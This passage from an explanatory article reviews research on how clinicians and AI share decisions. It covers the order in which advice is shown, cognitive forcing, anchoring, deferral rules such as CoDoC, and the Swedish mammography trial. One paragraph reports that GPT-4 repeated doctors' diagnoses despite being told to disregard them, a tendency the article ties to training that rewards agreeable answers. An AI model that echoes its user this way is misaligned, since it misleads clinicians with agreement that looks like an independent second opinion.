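| AI first | The file opens with "intensive care" on the screen, and the clinician decides | 67 | 14 |
| AI second | The clinician enters "ward", sees "intensive care", then keeps or changes the entry | 28 | 4 |
| On request | The clinician examines the patient and presses a button to see the AI's answer or its reasons | 25 | 4 |
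| Secondary help | The screen shows the risk of sudden deterioration, and the clinician works out what that means for the placement | 16 | 7 |
| Guided dialogue | The AI asks about breathing, then pain, then who is at home, and finally suggests a place | 6 | 1 |
| Adjustment | The clinician corrects an oxygen reading, and the AI revises its answer | 9 | 3 |
| Delegation | The AI places the patient itself or hands the case to the clinician | 9 | 1 |

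The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. Another five health-care sequences were too complex to fit any pattern.

These counts describe what researchers have built, which may differ from what hospitals use or what works best. Gomez and colleagues think showing the AI's answer first is popular because it is the simplest way to show the effect of adding an AI. Showing it after the person has answered is popular partly because it lets researchers separate the AI's influence from the person's own view. The reliance rates *a* and *b*, for example, require an answer from before the advice. Researchers use this order to measure overreliance, and it has also been proposed as a way to reduce it.

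The review covers 105 articles, but its evidence is limited. Participants were not experts in 60 of the 108 decision tasks, and 39 studies used a simulated AI. People asked for the AI's answer itself in 14 sequences, but they could make the decision without it in only three of these, so the review contains little about people who choose not to ask. Its coverage also ends seven months after the release of ChatGPT, which may be why guided dialogue is rare in it.

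### How the order could change a judgement

A clinician who sees "intensive care" first may anchor on it, meaning their judgement stays close to the first answer they saw. They might notice the low oxygen reading that supports the recommendation and stop looking before they reach the evidence against it.

A clinician who has already entered "ward" has the opposite problem, because they have their own decision to defend. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and regret reversals more even when the result improves. Reconsidering a finished case also takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption.

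Advice on request saves the clinician the effort of reading it for patients who seem straightforward. But people tend to ask when they feel unsure, so they may miss advice that would correct errors they feel confident about. Suppose a clinician would misplace 16 patients out of 100, and feels unsure about 6 of those 16. If they ask only when unsure, the advice can correct at most 6 errors, however accurate it is. Gomez and colleagues also point out that people may ask for advice to confirm what they already think.

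### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, automatic judgement at the moment of decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

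Some participants had no AI help. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
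|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had never seen the wrong advice. Forcing also made no difference to overall accuracy, because people neglected more good advice, and this offset the gain from resisting bad advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing.

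The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a hospital can't use the experiment to choose between a button, a delay and asking for the user's own answer first. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. Across all the designs with AI help, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users, but the ratings do not show which design users disliked most.

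The study also used a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, to check who benefited from forcing. On meals where the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy for the full decision, ingredient and replacement together, from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. This difference is less worrying because both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the choice of ingredient alone.

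Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* similarly reports that, without any forcing steps, people who enjoy deep thinking rejected a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles more often.

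A gentler kind of forcing gives people part of the explanation and leaves them to complete it. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog*, apparently describing the same work, reports that the complete solution reduced overreliance more. That result fits the earlier maze experiments, where explanations helped when they made an answer easy to check.

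*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that shows people an AI's advice only when it might change their decision. In one experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition they saw the AI's answer from the start. In another they decided alone first, and saw its answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

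When advice appeared only after a disagreement, people rejected correct advice in 4.0% of all decisions, compared with 5.6% when it was always visible. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9%, compared with 2.1%. However, in another 1.9% of decisions the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to reconsider. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at about 93% with this design and 92% with constant advice. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people did significantly better when its answer was always visible.

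A triage tool that alerts the clinician only when its assessment differs from theirs would spare them many interruptions, but it would give no warning when both assign a patient the same wrong priority.

### Radiologists who answer first

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two most common ways to time AI advice, among professionals doing familiar work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

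The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. Findings just above and just below this threshold should be similar, apart from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 48% of the findings just above it and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 percentage points. Those who answered before seeing the output reported 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. This second group hardly ever revised their answers, so much of their gap probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the first group are good evidence of anchoring.

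Anchoring was weaker for critical findings, those that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported the finding in 76% of their answers, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

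Answering before seeing the AI's advice protected radiologists somewhat from its errors. On the findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI first. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. Over all findings, those who answered first scored 90%, those who saw the AI first 91%, and the AI alone 94%. The study had too few radiologists to reliably detect such small differences in accuracy.

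The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is disappointing, because when a radiologist and an AI independently reach different conclusions, the disagreement is a useful warning that one of them is wrong, and the radiologists mostly disregarded it.

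Answering first did not take noticeably longer. Radiologists who did so averaged 191 seconds per X-ray, compared with 189 for those who saw the AI's advice immediately, though individual speeds varied greatly.

### Doctors and chatbots

With a chatbot, someone also has to decide what to ask. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 doctors access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, alongside their usual reference sources. Another 25 had only the usual sources. Both groups worked through up to six written cases in an hour, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

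The doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference well within the range of chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so its help was lost somewhere between the questions they typed and the answers they wrote down. Goh and colleagues suspect the doctors' questions were the problem, because the research team had carefully refined its own instructions to GPT-4 when testing it alone.

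Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but fixed the steps in advance. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw GPT-4's analysis before forming their own. The other 43 answered first using their usual sources, then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4 and could revise their answers.

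Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second, while the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

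Both groups scored above the 75% that doctors scored without AI. That figure comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI second, so their improvement to 82% includes any benefit of looking at the case again. After they saw the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the structured collaboration. They may be right, but the later trial also had different doctors, with more experience of AI. In the earlier trial, 9 of the 25 doctors with the chatbot had used one at most once before, while only 6 of the 70 in the later trial had never used generative AI. The structured version also presented diagnoses, evidence and next steps in much the same form as the scoring rewarded. Randomly assigning doctors to the plain or the structured chatbot would test the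 effect of the structure better than comparing trials from different years.

In the later trial, the chatbot tended to repeat the doctor's answers when it received them along with the case, a problem the radiology study could not have had. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had gone first. The chatbot repeated the doctor's answers even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Language models tend to agree with their users, which Everett and colleagues link to training that rewards answers people like.

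A doctor who answers first to protect their own judgement can bias the AI's answer if the AI sees theirs. In triage, a clinician who types "I think this patient can go to the ward" may receive agreement that looks like a second opinion but adds little evidence. A hospital can avoid this by having the model analyse the patient before it receives the clinician's entry, and displaying the model's answer only after the clinician has made that entry.

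### Advice on request

Kokje and colleagues also tested advice on request in an experiment with 80 people. Participants either saw the AI's answer with each pair of faces or had to press a key to see it. When they had to press a key, they did so in 26.5% of trials. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions, but when the AI was right, people did slightly better if its answer was always visible.

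People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. When the AI was wrong, participants did best on the pairs where they had not asked. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, so this doesn't prove that asking was harmful.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a rating of how similar the two faces were. They asked for it in 12.6% of trials, and in those trials they agreed with the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues think people ask for an answer when they can't decide, and for supporting information when they already doubt the answer. A clinician who presses "Why?" beside "intensive care" may therefore be looking for a reason to reject that advice.

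Outside the laboratory, people may stop asking for AI advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built from several language models to advise emergency doctors. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

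If a doctor opens the system for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the odds keep falling at that hourly rate, the doctor would open it for about 29% of patients after four hours and about 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but hours on shift are also correlated with the time of day, the number of people waiting and how many decisions remain for each patient. Hours on shift also don't readily explain a decline over four weeks, since each shift starts again from zero. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system was useful for. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when they consulted radiology.

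Doctors who ask for advice less often may be using their time sensibly. To find out, a hospital would need to know whether the advice would have improved the decisions doctors made without asking for it. The results don't show that the system made the department faster. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could be due to chance.

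A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah appears to describe the same study, at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. It lists the study as observational, comparing two wings of the emergency department, so differences between the wings could have masked or mimicked an effect. Low use would also have reduced any average benefit. If doctors consult a system for a third of their patients and it saves 15 minutes each time, the average saving across all patients is 5 minutes.

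### When advice is usually right and time is short

Delaying the AI's advice helps less as the AI becomes more accurate. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and, on the estimate above, lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The radiology figures give a break-even accuracy of about 67%. Both estimates are as rough as the earlier ones for withholding the answer, but neither supports making clinicians answer first when the AI is very accurate and all errors count equally.

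Medical AI can now be far more accurate than doctors on some tasks. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model, since replaced by newer ones, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. According to epocrates, most studies in this area tested older models and used written cases, in which the facts are already organised. In triage, someone still has to notice a loose oxygen sensor, and a clinician who reads the AI's advice of "ward" before examining the patient may be less likely to check the sensor.

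Time pressure weakens the protection that a first answer gives. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. Excluding the six doctors who had not followed the procedure raised it to 92 seconds, which was significant and would add 46 minutes over 30 patients. The delay might be smaller in triage, where decisions are quicker than written diagnoses, but a clinician with a full waiting room could still enter "ward" for everyone just to see the recommendation.

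A sincere first answer records what the clinician thought before the AI could influence them. The hospital can use these records to see whether unaided judgement is getting worse, and whether clinicians tend to change their minds in the right direction. It doesn't need one for every patient, and could ask for a first answer for a random sample of patients and whenever a clinician is about to send someone home, where a mistake is hardest to reverse. If the sampled answers become faster and less accurate as a shift goes on, clinicians are probably no longer using that step to think.

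## Dividing cases between the human and the AI

So far, a clinician has had a say in nearly every placement, before or after seeing the AI's advice. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the others to a clinician. The clinician has full control over the patients they receive but none over the rest, so the rule that sorts patients matters a lot.

### How a deferral rule works

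Suppose a triage model estimates that a patient has a 55% chance of needing intensive care, a 40% chance of needing the ward and a 5% chance of being well enough to go home. From records of earlier patients, the system also estimates that clinicians place patients like this one correctly 80% of the time. This is higher than the 55% chance that the model's best answer, intensive care, is right, so the system passes the patient to the clinician. For the next patient, the model gives the ward a 96% chance of being right and the system estimates that clinicians are right 95% of the time, so the system places the patient itself.

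The rule should also count the clinician's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as the average cost of all the decisions. In a simple version, a case that the AI keeps costs 1 if the AI is wrong and nothing if it is right. A case that it passes on costs 1 if the human is wrong, plus a charge *c* for asking. If *A*(*x*) is the AI's chance of being right on case *x*, and *H*(*x*) is the human's, the expected costs are:

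- keeping the case: 1 − *A*(*x*)
- passing it on: 1 − *H*(*x*) + *c*

The AI should therefore pass the case on when *H*(*x*) − *c* is greater than *A*(*x*).

The charge *c* is measured in errors. If *c* is 0.05, the hospital would accept one more wrong placement to save 20 consultations. The first patient still goes to the clinician, because 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, more than 0.55. But if the AI were 90% likely to be right about a patient and the clinician 93%, the AI would keep the case, because the clinician's advantage of 0.03 is smaller than the charge. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a hospital to count some errors as worse than others, so sending home someone who needs intensive care could count as far worse than an unnecessary night on the ward.

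### Thresholds and rules trained on human errors

The simplest deferral rule uses only the AI's confidence. For example, the model might hand over every case where its confidence is below 90%, regardless of who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed that this approach has the same objective as the general problem, which they call learning to defer, only if the human's expected error is the same on every case.

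They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them. Conversely, the model should pass on some cases where its confidence is fairly high if the doctor knows that illness particularly well. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness: if the human's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on members of that group.

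To learn such a rule, a hospital needs past cases with both the correct answer and the human's answer. One method trains the AI as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the human will be right, and compares the two models' confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the AI then learns to do reasonably well on all cases, including those it will never decide. A model too simple to handle every case would do better to specialise in those that people find hard.

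Their own method trains both parts together by adding one more possible output, "defer", to the model's list of answers. In triage, the model would choose among intensive care, ward, home and defer. With ideal training and no charge for time, each answer's score is its probability divided by 1 + *H*(*x*), and the score for "defer" is *H*(*x*) divided by the same number. For the first patient above, the four scores would be about 0.31, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.44, so the model defers. The drawback of specialising is that the AI may be a poor substitute when no clinician is available. (Later work, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews, extends the method to a choice among several experts.)

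Madras and colleagues tested their approach on simulated decision makers because real decisions were difficult to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag also used simulated experts for their chest X-rays. Simulated experts do not get tired, lose practice or change how they work when the AI takes some of their cases.

### A thousand scans

That omission can determine whether deferral helps. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 600 easy and 400 hard. The AI is right on 98% of the easy scans and 75% of the hard ones. A radiologist is right on 96% of the easy scans and 85% of the hard ones.

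| Who reads the scans | Easy scans right | Hard scans right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 588 | 300 | 888 |
| Radiologist alone | 576 | 340 | 916 |
| AI reads easy scans, radiologist reads hard ones | 588 | 340 | 928 |
| The same split, if the radiologist's accuracy on hard scans falls to 78% | 588 | 312 | 900 |

The split gets 12 more scans right than the radiologist alone and saves the radiologist 600 readings. If the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, a 90% confidence threshold would produce this split.

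A rule trained on the radiologist's errors could do better still. Suppose the radiologist is right on 95% of 320 of the hard scans but only 45% of the other 80, so the average is still 85%, while the AI is right on 75% of both kinds. No confidence threshold can separate the two kinds, because the AI is equally confident about both. The trained rule would leave the 80 scans with the AI, which would get 60 right instead of the radiologist's 36. The total would rise to 952.

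All these gains depend on the radiologist staying as accurate as before. In the last row of the table, the radiologist's accuracy on the hard scans drops to 78% once the easy ones are gone, and the split does worse than the radiologist alone. The break-even point is 82%, so a fall of only three percentage points would cancel the gain in accuracy.

Accuracy could plausibly fall, because a radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and a day of only difficult scans is tiring. But accuracy could also rise, since a radiologist with 400 scans to read instead of 1,000 can spend two and a half times as long on each.

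The deferral rule would not correct the problem. At 78%, the radiologist is still better than the AI on the hard scans, so the rule keeps sending those scans to the radiologist unless *c* is above 0.03. It compares the two readers one scan at a time and ignores how well the radiologist would read the hard scans after also reading the easy ones. The hospital might still prefer the split, which saves about 37 readings for each extra error, but it should know it is making this trade.

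Madras and colleagues describe the human in their model as a "fixed, unknown black-box". The example of the thousand scans shows that past decisions can't establish whether the human stays fixed, because people made those decisions under the old division of work. A hospital has to measure its radiologists again after the AI takes over the easy scans. It could also give them a random sample of those scans, which would provide practice and up-to-date evidence of how they compare with the AI.

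### Deferral in cancer and tuberculosis screening

The best-known medical deferral system is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to work with any existing diagnostic AI, including commercial products that a hospital cannot inspect or retrain. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

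CoDoC receives only the diagnostic AI's confidence score for a scan. It learns from past scans for which it has the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each possible score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI would do better. It sends the clinicians any scan whose score is in the range where it estimates they would do better, and they read the scan without seeing the AI's opinion. The hospital can decide how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

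Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. This process detected 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. CoDoC, deferring some cases to the same process, detected 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, while the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The diagnostic AI alone detected 64.9% and cleared 93.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives with CoDoC, though these rounded percentages imply a reduction of about a fifth.

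In a US dataset with a different diagnostic AI, CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for radiologists and 70.0% for the AI. It needed a radiologist for fewer than half of the scans. It also detected as many cancers as the radiologists did, but the test included only about 30 cancers.

The results for tuberculosis show that deferral has little to offer when the AI is already much better than the clinician. For each of five commercial AI products, CoDoC decided whether the product or a radiologist should judge if a chest X-ray justified further testing. It reduced false alarms for three of the products. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not improve on them. To find out whether a more flexible rule would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained one on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage,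 it hardly improved on the AI alone.

Radiologists may still have been better on some X-rays, but the AI's confidence score did not identify which ones. The score had the same limitation in the thousand scans, where the AI was equally confident about the 320 scans that suited the radiologist and the 80 that did not. A rule based on the X-ray itself might find a difference, but it would need more data, and CoDoC can work with small datasets and closed products because it is simple.

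All of these results come from simulated workflows, in which Dvijotham and colleagues combined the AI's outputs with opinions that clinicians had already given in their ordinary work. CoDoC did work for individual radiologists whose opinions it had not been trained on, but nobody in the study read only the scans that CoDoC would have passed on. The evaluation therefore rests on the same assumption as the figure of 928 in the example, that people would be just as accurate if they saw only the cases passed to them.

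### Assigning cases instead of sharing them

CoDoC doesn't show clinicians the AI's opinion on the cases it sends them. This seems wasteful, because in principle a prediction gives a radiologist more information, and they can always ignore it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists benefit from seeing AI predictions.

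The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw the probabilities that an AI assigned to various conditions, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

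The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. The radiologists also took about 4% longer. Access to clinical history did make their estimates more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines benefits and harms. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

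Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated each prediction as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 30%. If it has found nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%, because treating the AI's prediction as new evidence would count the shadow twice. The AI's estimate raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9, and multiplying the radiologist's odds by that factor would give a probability of 62%.

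The radiologists in the experiment did not go that far, because they also underweighted the AI. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in this example would end up at about 40%. The two mistakes partly cancel out here, so persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without correcting the double counting, could make them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated which X-rays should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 and the AI costs nothing, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, the charge *c* in the deferral formula is about 0.01.

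For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. When the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could correctly combine the prediction with their own information, far more cases would go to radiologists with AI help. The argument for dividing the work therefore depends on how people currently use predictions, and training might weaken it.

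Average accuracy improved with AI help for 48% of the radiologists, so a rule that never shows predictions would hold some of them back. The calculation also considered only one condition at a time, and again used the radiologists' accuracy on a full mixture of cases.

### A test of the division itself

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did test people under the new division. They point out that earlier work on deferral ignores how people's effort and expectations change when they receive a different set of cases. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used the results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested all five on people.

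Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the uncertain ones after seeing its assessment. Withholding the assessment made no detectable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements.

This is the most direct evidence here that dividing cases can work as planned. It does not show what would happen to a radiologist's skills over several years, because checking statements online requires no training and the participants had no professional skill to lose.

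The researchers also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, people would still receive a substantial though much smaller share of the statements. The result would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. The two strongest tuberculosis products showed the same pattern. Deferral improves accuracy only while people remain better than the AI on some cases and the system can identify those cases.

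People underused predictions in both experiments, but for different reasons. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested either training people to combine evidence or building AI that focuses on what people overlook. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist, because its predictions would repeat less of what the radiologist already knew.

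### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of dividing radiologists' work is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. In the standard screening group, every mammogram had two readers. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

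The AI therefore decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also advised the radiologists during the reading. The radiologists still judged whether the scan looked suspicious. The AI had much less authority here than in CoDoC, where it decides many cases without any human reading.

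Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

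Earlier analyses had found a 44% reduction in reading workload. If we ignore the meetings at which radiologists discuss disputed scans, that means about 12% of mammograms had two readers. A rule that always uses at least one radiologist can save at most half of the readings, while CoDoC saved two thirds in its simulation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first safety analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). False alarms affected 1.5% of women in each group. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without.

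Roughly two thirds of the rise in the detection rate from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer interval cancers appearing afterwards. Without AI, screening detected 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and a detection rate of 73.8% implies about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000. If screening with AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and interval cancers had not fallen at all, the detection rate would still have been about 78%. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit, but some might still have grown too slowly to cause harm.

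The trial can't separate the effect of the division from the effect of the advice, because the AI group had both. Removing a second reader is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found. The advice probably helped, and radiologists may also have found more cancers by paying extra attention to scans they knew were high-risk. The safest conclusion is that the division and the advice together saved a great deal of work without missing more cancers.

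A hospital that copies the rule also has to watch for software updates. In a retrospective comparison, a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had detected, and an older version to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the Swedish rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader. Other trials avoid this risk by using the AI only to add human review. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a discussion even if neither of them had flagged it.

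### Why people delegate badly

The clinician could pass cases to the AI, instead of the AI passing them to the clinician. This seems to protect human agency better, because a person decides which cases to hand over. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches.

Participants recruited online sorted 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories each time. Some worked alone, and others could hand any picture to an AI after learning how accurate it was. The researchers also simulated an AI that handed a human every picture on which its confidence was below the average human accuracy of 71.7%.

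| Who decides | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegates to people | 87.0% |

People gained little from being able to delegate, and the improvement was not statistically significant. When the AI delegated using a simple confidence threshold, accuracy rose ten percentage points above what the AI achieved alone, even though it had no information about which pictures people found difficult. Complementarity appeared only when the AI delegated. Nearly every partner improved the AI's results, including people who were much less accurate than the AI.

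Distrust of the AI does not explain the difference. In another experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues advised some participants to delegate whenever they felt less than certain. The share of pictures they delegated rose from 13% to 34%, but their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the system automatically delegated every picture that participants felt less than certain about, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as for the AI alone.

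People delegated willingly and consistently, but they misjudged their own ability. On easy pictures, their certainty matched their accuracy. On hard ones, where fewer than 70% of people found the right answer, certainty and accuracy were unrelated. Fügener and colleagues call the missing skill metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. In a further experiment, showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after every picture changed neither accuracy nor how often people delegated.

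A clinician might know their own limits better than someone paid a few cents per picture to sort images. Fügener and colleagues cite research suggesting that training improves metaknowledge very little, but they did not test professionals. The 87.0% is also a simulated result, based on people who classified all 100 pictures. They might have done better or worse if they had received only the pictures that were difficult for the AI.

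The AI's advantage also depends on its confidence being informative. Fügener and colleagues checked this by blurring the pictures, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. Delegating to people still raised accuracy by about nine points at the best threshold. A hospital can't assume that an AI's confidence will be equally informative with a new scanner or an unfamiliar disease.

In triage, these results support letting the AI propose which patients need a clinician and letting clinicians take over any patient left to the AI. Clinicians would not have to work out which cases they judge poorly, and they could still act on something the AI has no record of, such as how ill a patient looks.

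### Explaining who gets the case

When the AI and the clinician divide the patients, someone may need to know why the AI placed one patient and the clinician another, as well as the reason for each placement. *Task delegation from AI to humans*, a study based on a literature review and interviews, argues that delegation from AI to people creates tensions that the usual remedies do not fully resolve.

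A clinician who receives a patient from the AI needs to know why it deferred to decide what to do. The AI might have deferred because a blood test was missing, because it had seen few similar patients, or because it could not choose between intensive care and the ward. Under a separate rule, it might also pass on cases that raise a moral question. A counterfactual explanation can be particularly useful here. For example, if the explanation says that the AI would have placed the patient itself with an oxygen reading from the past hour, the clinician can take that reading.

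This explanation can reveal the AI's prediction for the patient. If the screen shows 55% for intensive care and 40% for the ward, the clinician has seen an uncertain prediction, the kind that made the radiologists less accurate. The hospital could instead say only that the AI was unsure, or name the missing information. Even without an explanation, a clinician who knows the rule can infer that the AI lacked confidence.

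When the rule for dividing cases is trained on human errors, the AI may keep a case because of how clinicians have performed rather than because of anything about the patient. For example, it might keep all patients with a rare illness because clinicians at this hospital usually place them wrongly. Clinicians should know this, since they could seek training or point out that the records are out of date. They might also contest the estimate of their errors, which they cannot do if the screen shows only that the AI was confident.

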